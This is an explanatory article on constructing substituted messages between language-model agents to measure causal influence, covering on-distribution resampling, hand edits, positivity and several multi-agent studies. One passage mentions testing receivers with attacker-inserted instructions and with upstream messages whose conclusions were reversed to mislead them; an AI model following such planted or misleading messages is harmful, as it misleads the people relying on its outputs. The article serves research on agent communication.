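# How to build counterfactual messages between language-model agents that the sender could have written

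## What a counterfactual message is and when a sender could have written it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a context and writes text to call tools, take actions or address other agents. Many systems combine several agents. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how such agents communicate, describes the usual arrangement, in which a planner proposes a strategy in writing, a critic replies in writing, a coder revises the plan, and the messages also serve as a log that people can inspect. A counterfactual message is a text that an experimenter puts in place of a message one agent actually wrote, to see what the agent reading it does differently.

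The sender is the agent whose message the experimenter replaces, and the receiver is the agent that reads the replacement. The logged message is the sender's original text, and the substituted message is the text that replaces it.

In an invented example, a testing agent runs a software project's test suite and reports to a release agent that all tests pass. The release agent then decides whether to ship the new version. An experimenter reruns the release agent many times with the report unedited, and it ships in 90% of the reruns. The experimenter wants to know how the decision would change if the tester had expressed doubt. Doubt is therefore the target feature, the property of the message whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. When the experimenter has the tester write the report again from exactly the same starting point, 2% of the new reports express some doubt.

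### Why replace a message instead of reading the transcript

The transcript of this run shows a clean report followed by a release, but not whether the report led to the release. The release agent might have shipped after an ambiguous report, or without any report, because its instructions favour speed.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) study debates in which copies of one model exchange answers. They argue that nobody can tell from a transcript alone when a peer changed a model's decision or what in the peer's message changed it. In their control condition, agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers, and some still changed their answers. So when a model changes its answer after reading a peer's message, the message may not be the cause. To find out which part of a message influenced the receiver,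 the researchers gave it four versions of the same round: the peers' full responses, only their final answers, only their reasoning, and no peer text.

The receiver's own explanation is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Batra and colleagues also stopped agents just after they had read what their peers wrote, before they had written any reasoning, and forced them to answer. On Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, 65.4% of the agents that went on to change their answer in debate already gave the new answer at that point, against 22.3% in the control condition. In such cases, the agents' later reasoning seems to elaborate on a choice they had already made. The gap was much narrower on Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% against 35.4%), so how far the written reasoning can be trusted varies by model.

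Asking a language model to read the transcript and assign blame does not work well either. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a best accuracy of about 14% at naming the step that caused a failure on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs. Shah instead changes a step and lets the agent make every later decision anew. This is repeated many times because an agent that samples its output can reach different outcomes from the same step. Shah tested the method on synthetic cases with planted causes, which is good evidence that the arithmetic works but weaker evidence about messy real runs. The logic of intervening does not depend on this one tool, however.

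### One whole text for another

Researchers can intervene more finely inside a single neural network. In activation patching, they overwrite part of the network's internal state, a long list of continuous numbers, with values the network computed on another input. They can also add a small fraction or a large multiple of the difference between two states.

A written message in transit can't be adjusted this way. As Liu describes it, the sender's internal state yields a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), the sender picks one token, and the cycle repeats. The receiver then encodes the finished sequence into its own internal state. Each pick discards what the sender's state held about the alternatives and their relative probabilities, unless the words express it. There is no message one tenth of the way from "all tests pass"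 to "some tests may be failing". The smallest possible change is a single token, and even that can reverse the meaning, as when "no" replaces "all" in the tester's report. So to make a report slightly more doubtful, the experimenter has to replace the whole text with one that uses different words.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that talk before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, used both kinds of intervention. In the text, the researchers inserted one of two fixed partner messages, one appealing to mutual benefit and the other putting the speaker's own interest first. Inside the model, they used the difference between the average internal states that the two messages produced as a direction, and removed it from the state whenever the agent chose an action. The internal direction can be scaled by degrees, while the two fixed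 messages allow no intermediate steps.

Some experimental systems pass internal states directly from one model to another, and these messages can be replaced too. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) replaced the sender's internal message with one of roughly the same length from a different test case, and left the rest of the receiver's computation unchanged. But text is still the normal channel, and according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively through natural language.

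Counterfactual messages could be implausible even if the channel were continuous. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that activation patching assumes the network could realistically be in the patched state, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. In their simplest example, all the natural states lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one natural state with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a state outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Similarly, an experimenter can combine ordinary parts into a report that the tester would never send.

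### The sender's output distribution

To say what a sender would or would not send, one needs a description of everything it might have sent. Write m for a message and c for the sender's context, meaning all the text the model receives before it starts to write. The sender's output distribution, p(m | c), gives the probability of each possible message in that context. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a message is a product:

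p(m | c) = p(m₁ | c) × p(m₂ | c, m₁) × … × p(end | c, m)

Each factor in a message's probability is the probability of the next token given the context and the tokens so far, and the last factor is the probability of stopping. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of agents in the same way, with one agent reading a context and drawing one whole message at each decision point.

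An experimenter has to hold fixed several things that the notation doesn't show. One is the model itself, since another model with the same context has a different distribution. Another is the context, which includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that set the agent's role), the conversation so far, and private information, such as the test log in the example. The release agent never sees that log, but the tester's likelihood of expressing doubt depends largely on what is in it. Doubt may be common if one test passed only on its third attempt, and may be very rare if every test passed the first time.

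Sampling settings matter just as much. The program divides the token scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that whether the tester expresses doubt depends on a single choice between two tokens, and that the odds against the doubtful one are 49 to 1 at temperature 1, which gives the 2% in the example. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 49² to 1, and the rate of doubt falls to about 0.04%.

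A top-p cut-off is harsher. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and gives every other token a probability of zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is" after the words "My name". With p set at 0.95, the cut-off keeps only "is", so the model can't write "My name was", although nothing is wrong with the phrase. In the same way, if the tester's model assigns 0.96 to a full stop after "All tests pass", a cut-off of 0.95 rules out every report that begins "All tests pass, but".

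Even with all of this fixed, the probabilities can vary slightly. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list causes on the provider's side, including other requests that the hardware processes in the same batch and unannounced changes of model version. An experimenter who draws new reports from a hosted model weeks after the original run may therefore be drawing from a slightly different sender.

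The 2% in the example is the probability of a class of messages, the sum of p(m | c) over every report that expresses doubt. Any one report has a tiny probability. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. That is too many to list, so researchers sample the alternatives. The logged message also has a small probability, so a small p(m | c) does not by itself make a message implausible, and any test that relies on likelihood has to allow for this.

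Sampling the alternatives requires all of c. Chen and colleagues set a similar condition for the rerun after the swap, which is exact, apart from sampling noise, when the record contains everything that affects the continuation. They do not guarantee an exact rerun if the release agent also consults a live database whose earlier contents nobody saved.

### What "could have written" means

The most useful definition comes from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a study that changed sentences in the middle of the reasoning a single model writes before it answers. The study calls a change on-policy if "the model could have plausibly produced the new text" from the reasoning that came before it, and off-policy otherwise. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the rule by which an agent chooses what to do.) For messages between agents, on-distribution and off-distribution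 make the same distinction with respect to p(m | c).

This definition depends on the word "plausibly", but Macar and colleagues attach no number to it. Asking only whether the sender could have written a text does not help, because without a probability cut-off every token remains possible, and with one some natural sentences become impossible. Experimenters instead need to judge how closely the text resembles the messages that this sender produces in this context, under the settings of the original run. A text can pass this test even if the target feature is rare. For example, a doubtful report that the tester itself produced on a fresh draw is on-distribution, even though 98% of the draws contain no doubt.

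Between two agents, whether a message is on-distribution depends only on the sender. In reasoning text, the same model writes and reads each sentence, and it still has the preceding words in view when it reads. The release agent, by contrast, has never seen the tester's log, so it may find nothing odd in a report that the tester could not have written, and it may be surprised by one that is typical of the tester.

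A substituted message can fail this standard in two ways. It can be out of character, meaning that the sender would be very unlikely to write it in any context. If the tester always reports in terse lines with counts of passed and failed tests, "honestly, I'm a bit worried about this one" is out of character. The message can also be out of place, meaning that the sender does write it elsewhere but would not write it here. Suppose the experimenter copies "two integration tests timed out, recommend holding the release" from another run, in which two tests did time out. The message matches the tester's style, but it is out of place because the log in the present run records no timeout.

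The off-policy material that Macar and colleagues used has both problems. Sentences written by people or other models are liable to be out of character, and sentences the same model wrote in other contexts are liable to be out of place. In their experiment, inserting such sentences changed the model's decisions less than sentences it had produced in the context at hand. Someone who knows the tester's style can spot an out-of-character message without opening the log, but detecting an out-of-place message requires comparing it with c.

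Models can sometimes detect text they didn't write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models by replacing one of a model's earlier turns in a conversation and asking it to tell originals from replacements. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement. A receiver may be worse at judging another agent's messages than its own, but its silence is still weak evidence that it took a substituted message to be genuine.

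### The word "counterfactual", and three ways to make a message

In the strict sense, a counterfactual changes a cause but holds fixed the random noise behind the outcome already observed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from an intervention, which changes the cause and then draws a new outcome. The paper treats each token choice as adding random noise to every candidate's score and picking the highest total. The method infers noise that would have produced the text the model wrote, then reuses that noise after the change. It could be used to estimate what the tester would have written in the same run if its log had shown a flaky test. Shah and Chen and colleagues apply the word "counterfactual" to fresh draws, and most experiments with messages need only this looser sense. For the release agent, such an experiment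 would rerun it many times with a doubtful report and measure how often it ships.

There are three common ways to make that report. For a hand-edited message, a person or a fixed rule writes, deletes, shuffles or relabels text, for instance by adding "but I am not certain" to the end of the tester's report. For a minimal edit, the experimenter asks a model to rewrite the report to express doubt while changing as little else as possible. For a resampled message, the experimenter draws new reports from the tester in the same context and keeps only those that express doubt, about one in fifty.

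## Choosing the comparison before choosing the message

The choice among these three methods depends on what the experimenter wants to compare. Here g(m) is the probability that the receiver takes the action of interest after reading message m, with the rest of its context held fixed. In the example, the action is shipping the new version, and g for the logged report is 0.90, estimated from the unedited reruns.

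### Four comparisons

Suppose further reruns give these invented results. The release agent ships 70% of the time if it gets no report. On average, it ships 90% of the time after a fresh report without doubt and 30% after a fresh report with doubt. After one sentence the experimenter typed, "All tests pass, but I am not certain", it ships 55% of the time.

Let L be the logged report, ∅ the absence of a report and T the typed sentence. Let g₁ and g₀ be the averages of g over the tester's draws with and without doubt. The average over all of the tester's draws is then

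ḡ = Σ p(m | c) g(m) = 0.02 × g₁ + 0.98 × g₀ = 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.888

| Comparison | Formula | Result in the example | Must the substituted message be on-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged message against no message | g(L) − g(∅) | +20 points | There is no substituted text, but the gap may confuse the receiver |
| Logged message against an average draw from the sender | g(L) − ḡ | +1.2 points | Yes |
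| Draws with the target feature against draws without it | g₁ − g₀ | −60 points | Yes, on both sides |
| Response to one specified text, whoever might write it | g(T), or g(T) − g(L) | 55%, or −35 points | No |

The logged report raised the release rate by 20 points compared with no report, and by 1.2 points compared with the tester's usual output. The second figure is small because nearly every other report sampled from the tester would also have led to a release, so it doesn't show that the release agent ignores the tester.

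An experimenter can remove a message without judging what the sender could have written, but the removal can disrupt the receiver. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that a neural network may fail when its incoming messages are set to zero, even if they held no useful information, because the network is sensitive to unfamiliar input. They recommend training the agents from scratch with and without the channel. That is rarely practical with a large language model, but the experimenter can at least remove any mention of a tester's report from the release agent's instructions, so that the agent doesn't expect one.

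The typed sentence doesn't have to resemble anything the tester writes. A test of how the release agent handles garbled text, or an instruction that an attacker has slipped into the channel, needs strange input. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reversed the conclusion of an upstream agent's message but kept its cited evidence and step-by-step format. Changing a correct conclusion to a wrong one lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations of receiver and question-answering benchmark tested. This is good evidence that receivers follow the stated conclusion. But the experiment didn't estimate how often an upstream agent would attach the wrong conclusion to that evidence, so it can't show how much harm such messages do in normal operation.

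The stated source of a text matters too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* replayed each game decision under seven prompts. One showed the partner's real message, another presented the same words as the agent's own earlier public statement, and a third presented the agent's own words as if the partner had sent them. An experimenter who reports g(T) should therefore say who the receiver was told T came from.

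Draws with the target feature usually differ from the other draws in more than that feature. If the tester's doubtful reports also tend to be longer and to name a flaky test, the 60-point fall is the combined effect of all these properties. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) calls this the natural effect. The isolated effect is the effect of the feature when the rest of the text has the same distribution on both sides. Keeping only the doubtful draws gives the natural effect, which is the right one for predicting what happens when this tester reports doubt. Finding the effect of the words of doubt alone requires matching the draws on their other properties or editing the text.

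Experimenters can also change what the sender knows and let it write its own message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of agents that exchange internal states, used 1,000 pairs of cases in which the receiver's context stayed the same and one fact on the sender's side changed. If the receiver's answer changed to match, the information could only have come from the sender. In the example, the experimenter would add a timeout to the tester's log. The tester could plausibly write the new report from the altered log, though not from the original, and the result would show how the release decision depends on the tester's evidence.

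### Messages the sender never sends

Comparing draws with and without doubt requires both kinds of report to have a non-zero probability in context c. In causal inference, the general requirement that every condition being compared has a non-zero probability among comparable cases is called positivity or overlap. If a top-p cut-off rules out every doubtful report, g₁ is undefined because there are no such reports to average.

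The experimenter can still type a doubtful report T and measure g(T), since the release agent will read text that the tester would never send. Old logs don't allow this, because they record no outcome for a text that never occurred. But p(T | c) is zero, so g(T) has no weight in any average over the tester's behaviour. To present g(T) as the effect of the tester's doubt, the experimenter has to assume that the release agent would treat a doubtful report from the tester as it treated the typed one. Sampling more reports from the tester can't check this assumption, because none of them would contain doubt.

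Koo, Stuart and colleagues distinguish two kinds of positivity violation in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026). A structural violation involves a value the data could never contain, as with the top-p cut-off. A practical violation involves a value that is possible but so rare that the estimate depends mostly on the statistical model. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, the tester expresses doubt in about one report in 2,400, so 10,000 draws would yield about four such reports.

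Koo and colleagues also give an example of the extra assumption needed for an unsupported value. They assume a limit on how fast the outcome can change as the treatment moves away from well-supported values, which yields a range instead of a single estimate. For messages, let S be the well-supported message nearest to T, d the distance between them, and K the maximum rate of change. Then g(T) lies within K × d of g(S). In their study of pesticide mixtures and maternal hypertension, apparent protective associations did not hold up once they allowed for modest variation outside the supported region.

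Distance has a fairly clear meaning for pesticide exposures but is much harder to define for text, since changing one word may reverse the decision. K would have to be so large that the experimenter would learn almost nothing from the range.

Positivity also depends on how much the experimenter holds fixed. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out that a text determines its own features, so the probability of a feature given the full text is either 0 or 1. An isolated effect holds more fixed than a natural one, so the sender's own draws support it less often. If every doubtful report the tester writes also names a flaky test, no amount of sampling from the tester will separate the two properties.

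### Shifting how often the sender expresses doubt

Instead of forcing every report to be doubtful, the experimenter can ask what would happen if doubtful reports became more common. In *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017), Kennedy proposes multiplying the odds of a treatment by a factor δ. With δ = 1.5, a patient with a 1% chance of treatment gets a chance of about 1.5%, whereas the usual intervention would treat that patient for certain. If π is the tester's original share of doubtful reports, the new share is

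π′ = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

With δ = 5, the share of doubtful messages rises from 2% to 9.3%, and the release rate falls from 88.8% to 84.4%. The experimenter can calculate both figures from the messages already collected by counting each doubtful one five times.

Multiplying zero odds by δ leaves them at zero, so the shift does not change a tester that never expresses doubt. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is why such effects can be identified without positivity. But the 4.4-point fall is for a tester that is somewhat more likely to express doubt, and we can infer little from it about what would have happened if the tester had expressed doubt in this run.

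Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, apply a similar idea to text. Their running example is an instructor who wants to know what in a course description attracts students. They argue that the effect of one exact paragraph against another usually can't be estimated, since most paragraphs occur only once, and would be of little use anyway, since nobody wants the same paragraph for every course. They instead give each text a score f between 0 and 1 for how strongly it displays a feature, such as the share of readers who would call it formal, and reweight the texts that do occur:

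with the feature: p(m | c) × f(m) / f̄

without the feature: p(m | c) × (1 − f(m)) / (1 − f̄)

Here f̄ is the average score. Wibisono and Wang do the reweighting within groups of texts that share their other properties. If the reweighting also changes those other properties, they call the result a bundled policy, which resembles the natural effect. The graded score suits hedged language because a report that half of readers would call doubtful contributes to both sides, so the experimenter doesn't have to give it a yes-or-no label.

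### Information that a message carries and information that the receiver uses

Comparing a message with an average over the messages its sender could have sent predates language-model agents. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in two games where players harvest a limited supply of apples and can send one another symbols, and rewarded each agent for influencing others. To measure influence, they compared the receiver's action probabilities given the symbol it got with the average of those probabilities over all the symbols the sender could have sent, weighted by how likely the sender was to send each one. They held the receiver's observations and memory fixed, since earlier events might otherwise account for both the symbol and the action.

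In the notation above, this compares g(L) with ḡ. Jaques and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is never negative. Subtraction would fail over many runs because the average of g(L) over the sender's draws is ḡ, so positive and negative differences cancel. The average divergence over the sender's messages is the mutual information between message and action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

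A low average can hide a strong response to a rare message. In the example, if g is 0.90 for every clean report and 0.30 for every doubtful one, the divergence in natural-log units is about 0.0007 for a clean report and 0.96 for a doubtful one, but the average is only 0.02. Jaques and colleagues found that influence was also uneven over time, with an agent's influence exceeding its own mean in fewer than 10% of time steps.

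Lowe and colleagues distinguished positive signalling, where a message is statistically related to what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does. Later audits rely on this distinction. When they trained pairs of agents on simple games with random payoffs, the messages came to predict the sender's next actions. But in 89.3% of the games with two actions per player, and in 99.9% of those with eight, the measured influence on the other agent was within 2% of its minimum.

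They then trained the agents again with scrambled messages, so that each agent received a random symbol instead of its partner's message. The link between an agent's messages and its own actions stayed about as strong (0.198, against 0.202 with normal messages, in the two-action games), because one network produced both the message and the action from shared layers. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. Random symbols suited this test because the aim was to remove all information from the channel, not to imitate the sender.

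Their measure of listening, the causal influence of communication (CIC), also weights each message by the sender's probability of sending it. When there are too many messages to list, they suggest sampling a small set from the sender, as an experimenter does when drawing new reports from the tester. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes a high CIC as necessary and sufficient for positive listening. "Necessary" seems too strong. If a sender always writes the same message, every draw is that message and CIC is zero, even if the receiver would act very differently without it.

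### An audit of latent channels

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu adapt these measures to language models. The messages in their audit are internal representations (the sender's cached internal states), not text. For each test question, the receiver answers in four settings:

- with the current-example message, which the sender produced for this question;
- with an other-example message, which the same sender produced for a different question in the same test set, and which has roughly the same length;
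- with a self-generated message, which the receiver produced for this question through the same interface and with a matched amount of computation;
- with no message.

Five metrics follow from these settings.

| Metric | What it compares | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling (PS) | The message and a fact about the sender, mainly whether its answer is correct | Whether the message encodes that fact |
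| Positive listening (PL) | Current-example message against none | Change in the receiver's predicted probabilities |
| Causal influence of communication (CIC) | Current-example against other-example message | Change in the receiver's predicted probabilities |
| Content-attributable gain (CAG) | Current-example against other-example message | Change in accuracy |
| Self-substitution gap (SSG) | Current-example against self-generated message | Change in accuracy |

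On GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic problems, Zhang and Emu tested Qwen3-4B on 100 questions with three random seeds, and averaged over four other-example messages each time. With the current-example message, the model's accuracy was 1.00 percentage point lower than with no message. On its own, this figure suggests that the channel hardly matters. But it is the sum of two larger effects:

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

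A message from another question lowered the receiver's score by 6.17 points compared with no message. Replacing it with the right message raised the score by 5.17 points. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The SSG was −2.00 points, with an interval that includes zero, so there is no sign that the sender's message helped more than one the receiver could have written itself.

The pattern does not generalise. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the split on GSM8K was +1.67 = +3.96 − 2.29, with both signs reversed, though this result rests on 60 questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.00 points, and messages from the wrong question still raised it by 8.33 points. Some of the benefit evidently did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the question.

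Any reference message would divide the −1.00 into two parts that sum to it, so the meaning of −6.17 depends entirely on the reference that Zhang and Emu chose. An other-example message comes from the same sender through the same interface, but it concerns another question. The 6.17 points may therefore combine the harm from receiving any message with the harm from being misled by an irrelevant one. Their CIC therefore also differs from that of Lowe and colleagues, who compared messages the sender could have sent in the same situation.

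Zhang and Emu addressed realism by limiting noise, scrambling and shuffling to diagnostic runs. They say they check every intervention for how closely the substituted messages match the distribution of real ones and how unstable the receiver becomes, but they report no values for either. Their three hard checks test the software. One, for example, is that swapping the current-example message back in brings CIC and CAG to exactly zero. Without the missing values, readers can't tell how much of the −6.17 comes from implausible inputs destabilizing the receiver.

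A no-message setting also cannot replace a message from another example. *LatBridge* (2026) replaced increasing shares of an internal message with material from another example and found that a fully mismatched message and no message can lead to different results.

An experimenter could copy the four settings in text, but the mismatch would be easier to see. A report from another project would name the wrong files and tests, and the release agent might discount it for that reason alone. Drawing a new report from the tester on the same log avoids this problem. The experimenter then compares the logged message with the tester's average draw.

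## Editing the message by hand

Hand edits are the simplest substituted messages because they don't need the sender. But each kind of edit also changes something besides the target feature, so a null result means something different for each.

### Deleting the message

Deleting the message leaves the rest of the receiver's context unchanged, but it shortens the prompt and can disrupt a receiver that expects a message.

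Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, used deletion to find out which messages help. Their receivers chose between two answers to each question, once with an extra message from another agent and once without it. The questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several passages. On Qwen3-4B, 5.70% of the messages turned a wrong answer into a right one and 1.20% did the reverse, a net gain of 4.5 percentage points. Equal shares would have cancelled out, so an experimenter who finds no average effect from deletion should count the changes in each direction.

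The result also depends on what else the receiver has read. In both runs, the receiver had a summary of the agents' initial answers, so the figures measure what a message added to that summary. If the release agent ships just as often without the tester's report, it may have found the same information in a build log. It might still have stopped the release if the report had listed failures.

### Replacing it with neutral filler

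Replacing a message with filler of equal length keeps the later text in the same position, and the receiver still sees that the sender replied. This changes the content and usually also changes how normal the message looks. The hard part is finding neutral filler.

Text that is irrelevant to the question can still have a large effect. Batra and colleagues tested two kinds of filler on Qwen3.5-9B, using the test described earlier in which agents had to answer just after reading their peers. The filler replaced the receiver's own reasoning, not a message. Inserting "Let me work through this carefully", repeated to the length of the real reasoning, barely changed the result (a shift of 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero). But when they inserted reasoning that the same model had written for a different question, the gap between debate and the control condition fell from 43.0 points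 to 4.6.

They also used filler as the zero point for another measurement. They replaced disagreeing peers' messages with filler of the same token length, and compared the result with a run in which they blocked the receiver's attention to the real messages. (Attention is the mechanism by which most language models draw on earlier text.) Blocking should remove at most 100% of the messages' influence. It removed 132% on Llama-3.1-8B and 117% on Gemma-4-E4B, so these receivers favoured the peer's answer less when they could not attend to the messages than when they read filler. Either the filler itself influenced the receiver or the blocking disrupted it, and in both cases filler and blocking attention are not interchangeable as baselines.

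*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* provides a more direct comparison. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose between actions A and B, and the researchers measured how likely an agent was to switch from one round to the next. If p and q are the probabilities of choosing A in two adjacent rounds, the chance that two independent draws differ is

E = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

They replayed 38,400 decisions with the game history fixed and changed only the text block just before the choice. The filler was always the same four plain statements, such as "Grass is green," so its length did not vary with the length of the message it replaced. The table shows how far each text lowered E, in percentage points, compared with deleting the message.

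| Text shown before the choice | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Partner's words, shown as the agent's own public message | 4.38 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Agent's own words, shown as the partner's message | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Filler, introduced as unrelated text | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
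| Filler, introduced as the partner's message | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

For Granite, the partner's real message seems to have almost no effect on switching compared with deletion (−0.75 points), but it lowers switching by 10.17 points compared with filler under the same partner label. Most of that difference comes from the filler, which made switching more likely in all four models when it was labeled as the partner's message. An agent that receives remarks about grass in reply to a strategic question has evidence about its partner, or at least an odd prompt to handle. Likewise, a release agent that receives trivia from the tester might hold the release because the tester appears to be broken.

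If the receiver behaves the same after the logged message and after filler, the content of the message may not matter, or the filler may happen to push the receiver in the same direction. A third run with the message deleted helps tell these explanations apart. On Falcon, for example, the real message (4.40) and the unrelated filler (4.82) had nearly equal effects, but both differed from no message.

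### Shuffling the tokens

Shuffling a message keeps its length and all its tokens but destroys their order. Meng and colleagues used a shuffle that moves every token for their other reference run. They wanted to copy internal states between runs, which is easier if everything after the message sits at the same positions in both.

In the synthetic task, several agents share a passage that supports a wrong answer, while another agent holds evidence for the right one. The researchers ran the receiver on a shuffled message, then restored the internal states it had computed just after reading the original, at six depths in the network. In all three models tested, this moved the answer scores in the same direction as the original message had. This is good evidence that part of the message's effect passes through those states. However, the effect measured is the difference between a normal message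 and gibberish, so it includes any reaction the receiver has to gibberish. The study also used deletion and shuffling for different comparisons, so these results don't show how much the conclusions depend on the choice between them.

A shuffled message still contains information, because the receiver can recognise individual words. It can also acquire a new meaning. Suppose the tester writes "38 passed 0 failed", and each word or number is one token. Moving the last token to the front gives "failed 38 passed 0", which looks like a report of 38 failures. An experimenter should therefore average over many shuffles and read some of them. If shuffling makes no difference, the receiver may have been reacting to single words such as "passed", and deletion could still have a large effect.

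### Removing the answer or the reasoning

Cutting a component leaves the rest of the message in the sender's own words. It also shortens the message and can remove the conclusion or justification that the receiver expects.

Batra and colleagues measured the effect of each part in the debates described earlier. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions, divided equally between knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. They selected first-round contexts in which at least one peer disagreed with the receiver. If X is the receiver's previous answer and Y the disagreeing peer's, their measure is the adoption margin

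m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

The margin is measured in logits, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of Y over X by about 2.7. On Qwen3.5-9B, compared with no peer text, the answer-only message raised the margin by 0.59 logits, which multiplied the odds by about 1.8. The reasoning-only message raised it by 1.31 logits, which multiplied the odds by about 3.7. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined, and this share varied little by subject, from 66% on knowledge questions to 72% on safety questions. On Gemma-4-E4B the share was 60%.

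These figures may overstate how much the sender's argument influences the receiver. The researchers made the reasoning-only version by removing the line that states the final answer, but a worked solution often gives its result before that line. A receiver can read "so the total is 42" in the reasoning and adopt 42 without following the steps.

The separate effects of the two components also don't always sum to the effect of the full message. They do almost exactly on Qwen, but the sum is 0.69 logits too small on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.43 logits too large on Gemma. The estimated effect of an answer therefore depends on whether the experimenter removes it from a full message or adds it to an empty one. On Llama, removing it has an effect 0.69 logits larger than adding it. An answer that has no effect by itself could therefore still matter when reasoning accompanies it.

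Meng and colleagues found a similar imbalance on their synthetic task. Gemma-3-4B was right 89.65% of the time with the original message, 90.14% with only its facts and reasoning, and 52.22% with only its suggested answer. When the receiver was already right, the original message and its facts and reasoning both introduced errors, while the suggested answer alone left accuracy unchanged. The task makes this result more likely because the sender's evidence is new to the receiver, while a bare answer gives the receiver no reason to change its answer. Reasoning also outweighs answers in the debates, which is more telling because all the agents there have the same question and the same trained knowledge.

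A receiver may still follow the answer when the reasoning conflicts with it. In the experiment described earlier that reversed an upstream agent's conclusion but kept its evidence, the receivers tended to follow the conclusion. Reversal shows which part a receiver follows when the two conflict, which removal can't show because it tests each part without the other.

### Writing a new sentence

To study a feature that the logged message lacks, the experimenter has to add something. In the running example, suppose that the tester's log shows no failures and no retries, and that the experimenter inserts one sentence of doubt into the report:

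> unit 212 passed 0 failed
>
> payments 38 passed 0 failed
>
> I have to admit I'm not fully confident in the payment tests, so it might be wiser to wait before releasing.
>
> all tests pass

The added sentence is recognizable as an edit in several ways. Its tone is personal and apologetic, though the tester otherwise writes like a log file. It is a full sentence with a capital letter and punctuation, among lines that have neither. At 21 words, it is longer than the rest of the report. It also contradicts the results around it, since the line above records no failed payment test and the line below still reports that all tests pass.

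The release agent can notice all of this without seeing the tester's log. If it ships less often, it may be responding to the doubt, to the contradiction or to the sudden change of voice. If it ships as often as before, it may have dismissed the doubt because the counts looked fine. It might well react differently to doubt that the tester had a reason to express.

A more careful editor could change the second line to "payments 38 passed 0 failed 1 retried". This matches the tester's tone, format and length, and it contradicts nothing in the report. But the log records no retry, so the line is false. It also gives the release agent new information, so the experiment no longer isolates the effect of expressing doubt.

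Even a fluent sentence can mean different things in different contexts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* tested a fixed cooperative message, "I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round", and a selfish counterpart, each with a prompt in which the partner's last action was A and one in which it was B. On Gemma 2 9B, compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one raised expected switching by 11.90 points after A but lowered it by 24.32 points after B.

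On Qwen 2.5 7B, the differences were 3.20 points after A and −3.64 after B, which average to −0.22. An experimenter who ignored the partner's last action would have concluded that the wording made no difference. It is worth splitting the results by what the receiver had just seen the sender do before accepting a null result from a handwritten sentence.

### Changing who wrote it

Relabelling keeps every word of the text and changes only its stated source. It controls content more closely than any other edit, yet its effects can be large.

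Batra and colleagues swapped the contents of two slots in the receiver's prompt, one labelled as the receiver's own previous opinion and the other as a peer's. The receiver's preference shifted towards whichever text was labelled as its own, by 0.75 logits on Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 on Gemma-4-E4B. Because a label usually comes with a position, they also moved the receiver's own slot before or after the peers' responses, which shifted the preference by no more than 0.032 logits in any model. The swap labels the peer's answer as the receiver's own opinion and also removes that label from the receiver's real opinion, so the figures for the swap combine the effects of both changes.

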